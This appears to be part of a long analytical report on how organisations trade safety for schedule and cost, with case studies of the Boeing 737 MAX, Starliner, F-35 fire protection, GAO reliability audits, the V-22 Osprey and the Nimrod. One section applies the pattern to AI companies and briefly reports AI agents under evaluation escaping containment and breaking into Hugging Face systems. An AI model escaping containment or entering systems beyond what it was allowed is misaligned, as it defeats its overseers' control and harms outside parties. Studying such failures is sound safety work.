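- In 2013, an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates speed by computer as a check on the measured value. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training.
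- In June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and training.
- Boeing asked to leave out a modern crew-alerting system that helps pilots rank several warnings at once. It argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception.

The committee's staff say that synthetic airspeed may have improved safety and that the alerting system may have reduced the confusion in both cockpits, but they don't show that either would have prevented a crash. The 2,000 hours are also hard to judge without knowing how many hours remained.

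The day before the Lion Air crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the same aircraft during a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but not the use of the cut-off switches. The next crew therefore lacked this information, which could have saved the aircraft, when MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

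The case fits Vaughan's account only partly. The records show employees knowingly avoiding training and certification costs, which looks more like calculation than drift. But they don't show anyone concluding that the aircraft would crash and going ahead anyway. The committee's staff also found that the chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. He had received restricted stock options for his work on the programme after the first flight in January 2016.

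The incentive to ignore other people's losses explains less here, because Boeing bore a large part of the loss itself. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, according to a Guardian report that the committee cites. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS so that it uses two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and the company now recommends simulator training.

Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations. If they are right, the aircraft met its formal safety requirements but still lacked the protection it needed. In that case, counting broken or relaxed requirements would miss most of what went wrong.

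### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more recent case, and nobody was hurt. It carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. According to SpaceQ, five thrusters shut off during the approach to the station, and the crew lost full control of the capsule's movement. They regained it before docking. NASA later brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

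NASA published the findings of an investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. In its announcement, NASA said that its aim of having two companies able to carry astronauts to orbit had influenced engineering and operational decisions. This pressure was separate from the schedule, and Aerospace America reports that it at times overrode technical concerns. Having a second company protects against a rare event, because flights can continue if the first company has to stop. NASA was therefore giving up some safety on this flight partly to gain a different kind of security.

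The investigation also found schedule pressure, according to SpaceQ. Michigan Public (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that more than 30 launch attempts led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". If so, caution added to the pressure, because each cancelled attempt delayed the programme further and made the next cancellation harder to accept. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that Isaacman also complained that people had sometimes accepted earlier Starliner faults as an "unexplained anomaly". Engineers came to accept O-ring erosion in a similar way. However, Isaacman was a new leader criticising decisions made before he took charge, and he had reason to show a break with the past.

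Although NASA strongly wanted Starliner to succeed, it put safety first at the end of the flight and decided that the two astronauts in orbit shouldn't return in it. It had tolerated too much risk before the launch, but refused to accept more once the faults were obvious.

### Applying the pattern to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the research on such accidents and look for them at frontier AI developers. Their historical cases are *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve in a nuclear reactor stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. One of the mechanisms is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of work into departments and ranks stops safety information from reaching people who could act on it, even though nobody is trying to hide anything.

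| Mechanism | Older case | AI development, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*'s launch schedule had already slipped several times | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles |
| False assurance from earlier success | Shuttles returned safely with eroded O-rings | A model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, so people trust both the model and the tests |
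| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with faults informally and didn't report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules |

Barkett and colleagues argue that conditions at AI companies are worse than in the older cases, because all four mechanisms operate at once in companies that are mostly no more than a decade old. NASA had mature procedures to drift away from, and Boeing had 50 years of experience with the 737. Without a settled standard, whatever the industry does can become the standard, and then nobody notices a departure.

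Barkett and colleagues also see a shift in the burden of proof like the one at NASA. Companies often release a model in stages, to a few users first and then to more. If each stage goes ahead unless someone shows that the previous one failed, the people urging caution have to prove danger. They recommend instead that each stage require positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can stop a release not answer to those who want to ship it.

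The evidence that these mechanisms are already at work is weaker than the argument. Some safety researchers resigned publicly and said their companies put products first. People who resign and speak out are not a random sample of staff, though their accounts can still be accurate. Barkett and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment failed, but showing normalisation of deviance would also require evidence that staff had seen smaller failures beforehand and come to accept them.

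Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy. They say they have no "smoking gun", and that changes in companies' safety policies are as consistent with learning from experience as with declining standards. Engineers can remove an O-ring and measure it, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Many AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They also treat the process as the same in companies and governments, although the two have different incentives.

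Barkett and colleagues suggest a useful way to separate learning from normalisation. If a company is learning, its policy changes should follow new safety information. If its standards are slipping, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive over time. But a rival's new model can be both a competitive threat and a source of safety information. The timing of a change would then fit both explanations, and researchers would have to judge the reasons the company gave for it. Barkett and colleagues leave the test for future work.

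### What disasters cannot show

Cases like *Challenger* and the 737 MAX were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often standards slip or how dangerous slipping is. Suppose ten of 1,000 programmes end in disaster, and investigators find that standards had slipped in nine of those ten. Whether slipping went with a higher risk depends on how many of the 1,000 programmes let standards slip. If 900 did, including the nine, then 1% of them ended in disaster, and so did 1% of the other 100, so the risk was the same either way. If only 100 did, then 9% of them ended in disaster, compared with one of the other 900 (about 0.1%), and slipping went with a risk 81 times as high.

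The ten investigations would have reported the same findings in either case. To find out which case is true, someone has to count the programmes where standards slipped and no accident followed.

A 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues, cited by Barkett and colleagues, covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found signs of normalisation of deviance in every sector. This makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to NASA. The review doesn't show how common it is, because researchers studying normalisation have good reason to choose places where they expect to find it.

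Hindsight is also a problem, because after an accident investigators know which of thousands of messages mattered. Rasmussen pointed out that people hardly ever follow rules and instructions to the letter, and that strikers can disrupt a service by obeying all of them. Investigators can therefore easily find a broken rule after any accident, but finding one doesn't show that breaking it was unusual or that anyone should have known better.

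Some of the most striking quotations from Boeing need the same caution. They are evidence of pressure at the company, but the speakers did not predict what caused the crashes. In February 2018, an employee asked a colleague whether he would put his family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained on a MAX simulator, and the colleague said no. They were discussing faults in the simulators, a year after the FAA had certified the MAX. In June 2018, a factory supervisor warned a senior manager about quality on the production line, but the committee traced both crashes to MCAS and false sensor readings.

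Hindsight doesn't explain everything, however, because some warnings were specific when people gave them. The Morton Thiokol engineers named the part and the weather condition before the launch. Boeing's test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in 2012, six years before the first crash.

In response to the objection about choosing disasters, Barkett and colleagues limit their claim. They say they chose the cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and that they show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. This is a fair reply for the parts of the process that the records show directly. For example, Boeing's managers turned down synthetic airspeed in 2013 partly because of its cost, and that would be true even if no MAX had ever crashed. The reply is less convincing about causes, because if organisations with good safety records also have production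 pressure and separate departments, finding these at an AI company isn't much of a warning.

The records don't show whether safety was traded away first either. The House staff were investigating two crashes, so they looked for decisions that affected safety. They had no reason to list the cabin fittings or fuel-saving ideas that Boeing also turned down to save money.

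## What happened to fire protection on the F-35?

The record of the F-35 fighter shows when managers removed protections and when they relaxed performance requirements. It also doesn't depend on a crash having happened. Most of it comes from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports every year on weapons that other parts of the department are buying. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft in three versions: the F-35A for ordinary runways, the F-35B for vertical landings, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers.

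### What the programme removed

When a bullet goes through a fuel tank, fuel can spray into neighbouring compartments that are normally dry, called dry bays. Six of the F-35's dry bays were to have fire-extinguishing systems. DOT&E reported that in 2005 testers were still comparing the planned system with three alternatives by shooting at them. By the 2007 fiscal year, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the programme had removed five of the six systems.

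The programme had also removed a protective liner from one fuel tank. Tests showed that the liner worked and that, without it, a hit let large amounts of fuel leak into the engine. The Pentagon's director of live-fire testing, in which engineers shoot at real aircraft and parts, wrote to the programme urging it to reconsider the dry-bay decision. The test office recommended restoring both protections and reported that hits on the aircraft's composite skin were more likely to start fires than engineers had predicted.

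The programme was by then considering two more removals, which the test office advised against. Its executive steering board ordered them in 2008 to save weight, as DOT&E recorded in its report for 2012:

- **Fueldraulic fuses (9 pounds).** The F-35 uses pressurised fuel as the hydraulic fluid that moves the engine's exhaust nozzle. The fuses are valves, not electrical parts, and they cut off the fuel when a broken line makes it flow too fast.
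- **A coolant shut-off valve (2 pounds).** A flammable liquid called polyalphaolefin cools the aircraft's electronics, and one of its pipes runs just below the cockpit. The valve would stop the flow if the pipe leaked.

DOT&E's reports are inconsistent about when the dry-bay extinguishers were removed. The 2012 report dates the removal to 2008, along with the other two, but the 2007 report lists it as already done. The 2009 report also calls the removal of the fuses "recent" and that of the dry-bay extinguishers "prior". The dry-bay removal therefore almost certainly happened before 2008, although the steering board may have formally approved it later.

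Sources disagree on how much weight the removal saved. Time reported 11 pounds, the combined weight of the fuses and the valve. Capaccio (2013), in *Pentagon Mulls Restoring F-35 Safety Gear to Reduce Risk*, put the removed equipment at about 43 pounds, including the 2-pound valve. The larger figure probably also covers the dry-bay systems, which would then account for most of the other 32 pounds. But this is only an inference, and a 2010 statement to Congress gave 11 pounds as the saving from all the removed equipment, including the dry-bay systems and the liner. Even 43 pounds is about 0.15% of the weight of an F-35A.

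### What the live-fire tests found

In 2012, testers fired at the first F-35A test aircraft. One shot broke the coolant pipe below the cockpit, and the leaking coolant fed a fire that kept burning. The programme judged that a similar hit in flight would probably incapacitate the pilot immediately and destroy the aircraft. Another shot damaged the fueldraulic system and started a sustained fuel fire.

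DOT&E also reported a computer analysis in which removing the coolant and fueldraulic protections increased the aircraft's vulnerable area by 25%. This measure combines the size of each part with the chance that a hit there destroys the aircraft. For example, if a hit had a hypothetical 20% chance of destroying the aircraft with these protections, it would have a 25% chance without them.

Under its requirements document, the F-35 had to be less vulnerable than comparable older aircraft. Without the fuses, the valve and the dry-bay systems, it did not meet that requirement. The document listed four threats: two kinds of missile fragment, a 30 mm explosive incendiary shell and a shoulder-fired missile. No version met the requirement for the shell, and the F-35A and F-35C also missed it for both kinds of fragment. According to the test office, every version could meet the requirement for all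 four threats if all three protections were restored.

The same tests proved that the fires were dangerous, but not that the parts removed in 2008 would have stopped them, which gave the programme a reason not to simply put them back. The test aircraft was an early one that still had its fueldraulic fuses, but the leak was too small to trigger them and still large enough to feed a fire. The coolant leaked at 2.2 gallons a minute, whereas shut-off systems on other aircraft typically react at 6. A useful valve would have to detect a leak of 2 gallons a minute without constant false alarms.

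The evidence for the other protections was better. Earlier test shots had shown that a dry-bay system could put out fires from the most severe threats. DOT&E reported that engine tests in 2013 showed a shut-off for a damaged fueldraulic line could remove much of the vulnerability from such damage. It also said the 2-pound coolant valve could cut overall vulnerability by about 12%, averaged across threats and aircraft versions. Reversing the 25% rise in vulnerability would take a 20% cut, so if the two analyses are comparable, the valve could have restored more than half of the lost protection for less than a fifth of the 11 pounds.

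A manufacturing fault then showed that the F-35 was at risk of fire even without being hit by enemy fire. In January 2013, a fueldraulic hose failed on an F-35B in Florida because the hose's manufacturer had crimped it badly. The military grounded the F-35Bs for almost four weeks. The Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms* (2013) noted that the test office had identified the fueldraulic lines as a fire hazard only days earlier. Testers found the failure before take-off, but the test office said it could have led to a fire around the engine, and that an effective shut-off would have prevented one.

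### The case for removing the parts

Lockheed Martin spokesman John Kent defended the change in an email quoted in Shachtman's *Gajillion-Dollar Stealth Fighter, Now Easier to Shoot Down*. He wrote that combat analysis had found the survivability gains from the fuses and extinguishers to be "very small". He added that the steering board, with members from all nine partner countries, had approved the change, and that everyone agreed the weight was better used to maintain performance.

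In written answers published with a U.S. House of Representatives hearing of March 2010, Admiral Philman and General Trautman explained that the F-35 was required to be less vulnerable than the F-16C, an older fighter. The original design had exceeded that requirement, they said, so the programme gave up some of the excess protection. They compared a predicted 6% gain in survivability with 11 pounds of weight and $1.4 million in cost. They conceded that the reduced design did not meet the requirement for the 30 mm shell.

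The 6% and the test office's 25% could both be correct. Vulnerability concerns what happens after a hit, while survivability also includes avoiding the hit, and the F-35 relies heavily on stealth for that. Suppose an enemy hits 10 aircraft out of 100 and destroys 4 of them if they have the protective parts, or 5 if they don't. Vulnerability is 25% higher without the parts, but the number of surviving aircraft falls only from 96 to 95. The officers didn't define their 6%, so it may or may not have come from a calculation like this. Either way, a small average gain doesn't show that the protection is worth less than it costs.

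The cost figures conflict, so they don't settle the argument. Michael Gilmore, who then ran the test office, advised Congress to have the parts restored and argued, according to Shachtman, that losing two aircraft would cancel the savings. But Shachtman also reported the saving as $1.4 million per aircraft. Over 2,400 aircraft that comes to about $3.4 billion, enough to buy 30 F-35s at the $112 million price quoted in the hearing. Either the $1.4 million was not saved on every aircraft, or Gilmore's comparison was wrong.

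The case for restoring the parts depends heavily on which figure is right. If restoring them cuts losses from enemy hits by 20%, they would save 30 aircraft only if the fleet would otherwise lose 150, in one war or several. They would save two if it would otherwise lose just 10. These calculations leave out the pilots and use the 25% figure, which excludes the dry-bay systems. Even so, a reasonable official could reject the parts at the higher price but would have little excuse for doing so at the lower one.

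The partner countries' approval shows that the programme followed a procedure for accepting the risk, but it is weaker evidence of how large the risk was, since the board relied on model predictions. The board seems to have recognised this, because it asked for a new vulnerability assessment after the live-fire tests. Gilmore remained unconvinced in the meantime. *JSF Faces Fire Risk* (2010) reports his testimony to senators that hits on fuel tanks in tests had already caused sustained fires and that the removals had made combat losses more likely.

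Weight was a constraint, especially for the F-35B, which had to be able to land vertically on a ship with unused bombs and missiles on board. This was a key performance parameter; DOT&E's report does not describe the vulnerability requirement as one. In November 2012, with years of development left, DOT&E put the F-35B's estimated weight at 231 pounds below the limit. Eleven pounds would have used up about 5% of that margin. But the estimate had risen by 14 pounds during the year just from manufacturing changes and more accurate figures, so the programme could absorb increases of that size.

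### What happened after the tests

After the 2012 tests, the steering board told the programme to reassess the costs and benefits of the coolant valve. The programme formally accepted the extra risk from the fueldraulic system and declined to reconsider the fuses. The test office, DOT&E, asked the programme to restore both the valve and the fuses and to reconsider the dry-bay systems. A year later Lockheed Martin was working on a valve that could detect small leaks, but DOT&E had not received a design update or an official decision.

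The test office's report for 2019 gave later results, although the office was still evaluating the data and planned to publish an independent evaluation before the decision on full-rate production. The office assessed whether the pilot could eject safely after a hit and whether the aircraft could return to friendly territory. All three versions met the contract's requirements for safe ejection against three of the four threats. The F-35A and F-35C met the requirements for returning to friendly territory against two threats, and the F-35B met them against one. All three were less vulnerable than the F-16C to three of the four threats on both measures.

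The comparison with the F-16C is close to what the two officers told Congress nine years earlier, when they claimed the aircraft would meet the requirement with one exception. On that point, their forecast was more accurate than the 2012 assessment had suggested. The live-fire results in the 2019 report don't cover the coolant valve, so they don't show whether the aircraft performed this well with or without it. The programme had also not reached full compliance by then, although the test office had thought this possible with all the protections restored.

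### Did fire protection go first?

The F-35 programme later relaxed several performance requirements too. FlightGlobal described the 2012 changes to the turning and acceleration requirements as lowering the performance bar. A sustained turn is one an aircraft can hold without losing speed or height, and pilots measure its tightness in multiples of gravity, or g.

| Date | What the programme gave up |
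|---|---|
| By September 2007 | Five of six dry-bay fire-suppression systems and the fuel-tank liner |
| 2007 | Two planned test aircraft, to rebuild the contractor's financial reserve |
| 2008 | The fueldraulic fuses and the coolant shut-off valve |
| 2012 | The original assumptions for calculating the F-35A's range, and the F-35B's original take-off distance |
| 2012 | Sustained turn: from 5.3 to 4.6 g (F-35A), 5.0 to 4.5 g (F-35B) and 5.1 to 5.0 g (F-35C) |
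| 2012 | Acceleration from Mach 0.8 to 1.2: slower by 8 seconds (F-35A), 16 seconds (F-35B) and at least 43 seconds (F-35C) |
| By 2019 | Average repair time: from 2.5 to 5.0 hours (F-35A and F-35C) and from 3.0 to 6.4 hours (F-35B) |

Much of the order in the table reflects when the programme discovered each problem. The programme cut fire protection four or more years before it relaxed the performance requirements, but managers can't relax a requirement because of a shortfall they haven't found yet. They could estimate the aircraft's weight from drawings and knew early that it was a problem. The test office attributed the later changes in required turning and acceleration to evaluations of how the aircraft performed and handled. In 2007, the first test aircraft with the lighter design wasn't due to fly until May 2008. Deliveries then ran late, and DOT&E reported that the main test programme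 made only 16 of its 168 planned flights in the 2009 fiscal year.

The list is also incomplete, because the test office's live-fire staff looked for changes that made the aircraft easier to destroy and had no reason to record every bracket or cable that engineers had made lighter. Fire protection may therefore have been one of the last places where the programme looked for weight to cut.

Kent's email is more direct evidence of priorities than the dates are. By his account, the board compared fire protection with performance and chose performance. The decisions of 2012 are also informative, because by then the programme knew about both kinds of shortfall. It let both stand, turning down the fire-protection repair even though it was the cheaper of the two. Restoring a 5.3 g turn would probably have required a more powerful engine or a different wing, whereas a shut-off for the fueldraulic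 lines needed a more sensitive design and a few pounds of extra weight. In the same year, the programme suspended a series of live-fire tests on the F-35B's propulsion system for lack of money, without telling the test office.

However, the programme did spend money on one form of fire protection. The F-35 has a system that fills the empty space in its fuel tanks with nitrogen-enriched air so that they can't explode. Tests in 2009 showed that the system didn't keep oxygen levels low enough, and the programme redesigned it, partly because lightning, like enemy fire, can make a fuel tank explode. Until the programme fixed the system and the related tank vents, pilots had to stay 25 miles away from lightning and limit how fast they descended. DOT&E called both restrictions unacceptable even for training. Unlike the missing fuses and extinguishers, the faulty system interfered with everyday flying.

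## Is the F-35 typical of defence programmes?

The F-35's managers removed fire protection from the aircraft. Managers of other weapons programmes seem to have postponed safety and reliability work more often than they cancelled it. Most of the evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO's widest comparison is of reliability, an imperfect stand-in for safety.

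### Reliability in seven programmes

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) examined seven large weapons programmes, using their test reports and plans and interviews with the people who ran them. It included some older programmes with publicly reported reliability problems, and some newer ones to see how they were handling reliability during development.

GAO compared these programmes with four companies known for reliability work: the engine maker Cummins, the carmaker Ford, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the reliability software and services provider HBM Prenscia. It drew four practices from these companies and an annual engineering conference. Successful developers bring in reliability engineers early, set requirements that proven technology can meet, hold suppliers to those requirements, and keep using reliability analysis to improve the design.

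The companies try to find faults in individual parts before they assemble the whole product, because changes are cheaper at that stage. Cummins asks suppliers to show during concept development that they can meet its requirements, and it reviews reliability before a product moves to the next phase. Ford's staff visit suppliers' test sites and look at how they analyse failures. The military programmes more often waited for faults to appear in the finished system. The table shows which of four shortcomings GAO found in each military programme.

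| Programme | Development began | Brought in reliability engineers late | Set unrealistic reliability requirements | Put too little emphasis on reliability with contractors | Deferred reliability work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 tiltrotor aircraft | 1986 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F-22 fighter | 1991 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| EFV amphibious vehicle | 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F-35 fighter | 2001 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
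| JLTV light truck | 2012 | – | – | – | – |
| AMPV armoured vehicle | 2014 | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| VH-92A presidential helicopter | 2014 | – | – | – | – |

GAO concluded that the programmes often put schedule and cost ahead of the four practices, and that the weapons were generally less reliable than promised. The AMPV is the clearest example. Officials said the Army wanted to control costs and move quickly, so it based the AMPV on an older vehicle with known transmission problems. The programme then cut 7,500 miles of the contractor's reliability testing to reach the next phase sooner. It did the testing later, but by then engineers had lost the chance to find some faults early and try repairs on the prototypes.

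The table probably overstates how much practice has improved. GAO picked the older programmes partly because they had reported problems, and the newer ones had had less time to develop them. The comparison with industry is also skewed, because the companies had won awards or were known for reliability, while the programmes included known failures. Companies also cut corners. A manager at Thermo Fisher described a former employer that knew of a design risk, ran a test too gentle to trigger the fault, and later had to withdraw the product.

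There is still good reason to expect defence and commercial programmes to differ, because different parties pay for failures. Ford, Cummins and Thermo Fisher told GAO that reliable products save them money on warranty claims. With a weapon, the military pays most of the cost of failures, and operation and support make up about 70% of the weapon's lifetime cost. Contracts could shift some of this cost back to the manufacturer, but they often didn't. The F-35 contract included only two of the aircraft's five reliability targets, and GAO found shortfalls on the other three. The AMPV's contractor could have earned up to $16 million for reaching about 80% of the reliability requirement before production, but officials said it didn't try because the work would have changed parts shared with other vehicles and needed approval from several other programmes.

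### The amphibious vehicle and the presidential helicopter

The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV) was an armoured vehicle that the Marine Corps wanted to use on water and land. In its first operational assessment, in 2006, it averaged 4.5 hours between serious failures instead of the expected 17. It needed 645 unscheduled repairs and failed to complete its amphibious, gunnery and land mobility tests. Faults in the main computer froze the steering while the vehicle was in the water.

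GAO traced these failures to decisions made years earlier. The programme had no overall systems engineer and planned no dedicated reliability tests. It held its critical design review, which is supposed to confirm that a design is stable, before engineers had finished integrating the prototype's systems. The test schedule then left too little time to repair faults before the next round of tests. The contractor kept receiving award fees while reports showed poor reliability. After restructuring the programme, the Marine Corps brought in more engineers and started a serious effort to improve reliability. The programme still ended in 2011 because of continuing technical problems, delays and cost.

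The EFV doesn't fit the claim that protections against rare events go first very well. Marine Corps officials said reliability was not a priority during the original development, and GAO found that the programme concentrated on water speed, firepower and survivability instead. The programme therefore put survivability, which matters only if an enemy attacks, ahead of fixing failures that happened every few hours. Reliability was a key performance parameter, so a lack of formal status doesn't explain the choice either. The programme lowered that requirement substantially, to reflect more accurately how Marines would use the vehicle. Similarly, when the F-22 couldn't meet its only key performance parameter for reliability, the Air Force replaced that parameter with a target for aircraft availability, which the fighter had still not met by 2018.

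The VH-92A, the helicopter that carries the president, did better, and GAO attributed none of the four shortcomings to it. After abandoning an earlier attempt at a replacement helicopter, the Navy modified a commercial model of known reliability and designated none of its technologies as critical. A 2019 assessment still rated its suitability risk as high because the government-designed communications system and the environmental controls had failed, but officials said they were making repairs.

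The VH-92A programme may have avoided hard trade-offs mainly by setting less demanding requirements. Following GAO's practices also does not guarantee a good result. The JLTV programme had none of the four shortcomings, yet in 2018 the Pentagon test office judged every version of the truck unsuitable for operations, partly because of poor reliability.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Its development programme, unlike most of the other cases, ranked its priorities explicitly. According to GAO, the programme gave reliability and ease of maintenance roughly half the weight of other major performance measures, and put payload, range, speed and size ahead of both reliability and affordability. The programme also deleted, deferred or simulated so much of its development testing that it carried out less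 than a third of the original plan.

Four fatal Osprey accidents between March 2022 and November 2023 killed 20 service members. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the rates of serious Osprey accidents in the Marine Corps and Air Force in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 were 36% to 88% above each service's average for the previous eight years. It also found 28 unresolved serious and medium risks from possible failures of the aircraft's parts. Half of these risks had been open for about nine years or longer.

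The programme had, however, closed 45 of the 79 risks it had identified since 2010, meaning that it had put measures in place and accepted whatever risk remained. Mechanical failure also accounts for only part of the accident record. Moldafsky (2026) told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* that, of the 242 causes investigators cited for serious accidents, 138 were human error in flight operations and 73 were failures of parts or systems.

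Moldafsky also gave officials' reasons for the slow repairs. They had often not agreed on which repairs came first or who would pay for them, and they had no continuous process for reviewing plans and deadlines. Some of the engineering was difficult, and its funding changed with priorities. Improving a whole fleet also meant taking aircraft out of use in three armed services with fleets of very different sizes. The programme office had also communicated poorly with the units flying the aircraft. These reasons include divided authority and neglect as well as money.

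Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the Osprey for all three services, published its own review on the same day as GAO. NAVAIR blamed "limitations in material solutions, funding prioritization, and urgency", as quoted in Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). Of the 12 recent accidents it examined, all of the most serious class, part failures had contributed to seven, and in five a risk already in the programme's database had led to a catastrophe. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had included no way to track whether anyone acted on their recommendations.

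Judging each hazard separately can hide how dangerous an aircraft is overall. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the Navy's review listed 12 unresolved Osprey hazards that could each cause a catastrophe at least once per million flight hours. Each might look tolerable alone, but if each destroyed one aircraft per million hours, together they would destroy 12. NAVAIR's reviewers admitted that the command did not regularly check the accumulated risk against its airworthiness standards. The F-35 had more unresolved catastrophic hazards in total, but only two in this more frequent category. NAVAIR (2025) maintains that the Osprey is airworthy with its present controls.

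### Thirteen years to a time limit

The clutch between each of the Osprey's engines and its rotor gearbox can slip and then suddenly grip again, sending a surge of power through the drive system. The military first saw this hazard, called "hard clutch engagement", in 2010. Toropin (2023), in *Marine Corps Suspected Part Causing Osprey Clutch Failures in 2010*, used a Marine Corps document to reconstruct what followed. After the first incident, investigators identified the failing part as the input quill assembly, which contains the clutch. Engineers began a redesign in 2017. It failed in 2020, and they started another in 2022.

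In June 2022, both clutches of a Marine Corps Osprey failed together over California, and all five people on board died. The Marine Corps had not known that a double failure was possible, because none of its models had predicted one. Defense One (2023) reported that this was the second known double failure by Toropin's count and the third according to the programme office.

In February 2023, the services limited how long the part could stay in use. NAVAIR's *V-22 Joint Program Issues Bulletin to Restrict Flights* (2023) gave the growing number of incidents as a reason. Mechanics now replace the part every 800 flight hours. Laird's *The HASC V-22 Osprey Hearing* (2026) reported that the general in charge told Congress in February 2026 that the services had seen no hard clutch engagements since setting the limit. The military had recorded 16 over about 13 years, or 1.2 a year. At that rate,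 three years without one would happen by chance only about 2% or 3% of the time, although the fleet was grounded for part of this period.

The new design is due to enter service in late 2027, and Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) gives 2034 as the target for fitting it to the whole fleet, 24 years after the first incident. Engineers couldn't reproduce the fault in a laboratory, which explains much of this delay. The 13 years before the time limit are harder to excuse, because the services were able to impose it without knowing the cause, which was still unidentified in August 2023. However, with so few incidents, it may have taken years to notice that replacing older parts would help.

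### Warnings that did not reach the crews

The formal process for accepting risk broke down over a second hazard, tiny impurities in the steel of the Osprey's gears that can start cracks. The manufacturer and NAVAIR had known about the impurities since 2011, according to The Air Current. In the decade before November 2023, ten parts failed in flight because of them. Each time, the crew got a warning of metal chips in the gearbox oil and landed safely. But by the method used earlier for clean records, ten safe landings are still compatible with a chance of up to 26% that the next failure will destroy the aircraft.

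The manufacturer's engineers assessed the risk in 2014, 2020 and 2022, and two of the assessments rated it serious. Accepting a serious risk requires the users' agreement. Air Force investigators later asked the programme's head of safety whether anyone had obtained the Air Force's agreement for the 2014 and 2020 assessments. He didn't know of any acceptance, and said the risks "were not processed".

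On 29 November 2023, a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, killing all eight people on board. The crew had received the first chip warning 49 minutes before the crash. The flight manual at the time gave pilots considerable freedom to keep flying after such warnings, and the pilot continued the mission until the warnings became more serious. The aircraft's vibration recorder had picked up signs of trouble five minutes before the first warning, but the crew could not see its data in flight. Engineers had noted in 2014 that better vibration monitoring might reveal a growing crack. The Air Current reported that technicians were installing the first monitoring kits in December 2025.

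Crews must now land sooner after a warning. In March 2024, after the crash, the programme office also formally accepted the risk from the steel, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

The failure to tell pilots about the assessments fits structural secrecy better than cost-saving, because the assessments stayed in the programme office. Saving money is a poor explanation because telling pilots would have cost very little, although landing promptly after every warning would have meant abandoning some missions over a harmless chip.

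The permanent repair is to fit new gears made from steel melted three times instead of twice, which leaves fewer impurities. The Navy aims to finish fitting them by 2033. An internal assessment in December 2024 estimated that the new gears would reduce the risk by 85% but leave it in the serious category, according to The Air Current. Fourteen months later, NAVAIR's commander told Congress that they would cut it tenfold, from serious to medium, as Laird reported. The two estimates are close, leaving 15% and 10% of the original risk, but they put it in different categories, which affects who has to accept it.

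### Missing requirements and paper compliance

Programmes can also leave out a protection from the start rather than trade it away later. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) reports that, according to officials, many weapons began development without any high-level cybersecurity requirement. In nearly all the systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could defeat the weapon's mission. Programme managers still believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. According to one test report, a programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

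As with the 737 MAX, counting relaxed requirements would miss most of this problem. The neglect of cybersecurity also doesn't show that managers sacrificed it to save money, because many of them didn't recognise the danger.

A British case shows that a requirement isn't enough if people meet it only on paper. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger built into the design decades earlier.

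The Ministry of Defence had required a Nimrod safety case, a document that identifies the aircraft's hazards and shows that the risks are acceptable. Contractors and officials prepared one between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that they missed the danger largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying. He also blamed years of spending cuts and reorganisation after a 1998 defence review, because they had shifted leaders' attention from airworthiness to financial targets.

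The Nimrod is therefore evidence that financial pressure can weaken safety work outside the United States too. The ministry did pay for the safety case, but the pressure affected how carefully people did the work, which is much harder to see in a budget than a missing part.

### What the defence record can show

All these investigators had reason to expect trouble. Haddon-Cave was investigating a crash, and members of Congress asked GAO to examine the Osprey because of its accidents. Their findings show that programmes for several kinds of weapon, in two countries, can put schedule and cost ahead of safety and reliability work, but not how often this happens across all programmes.

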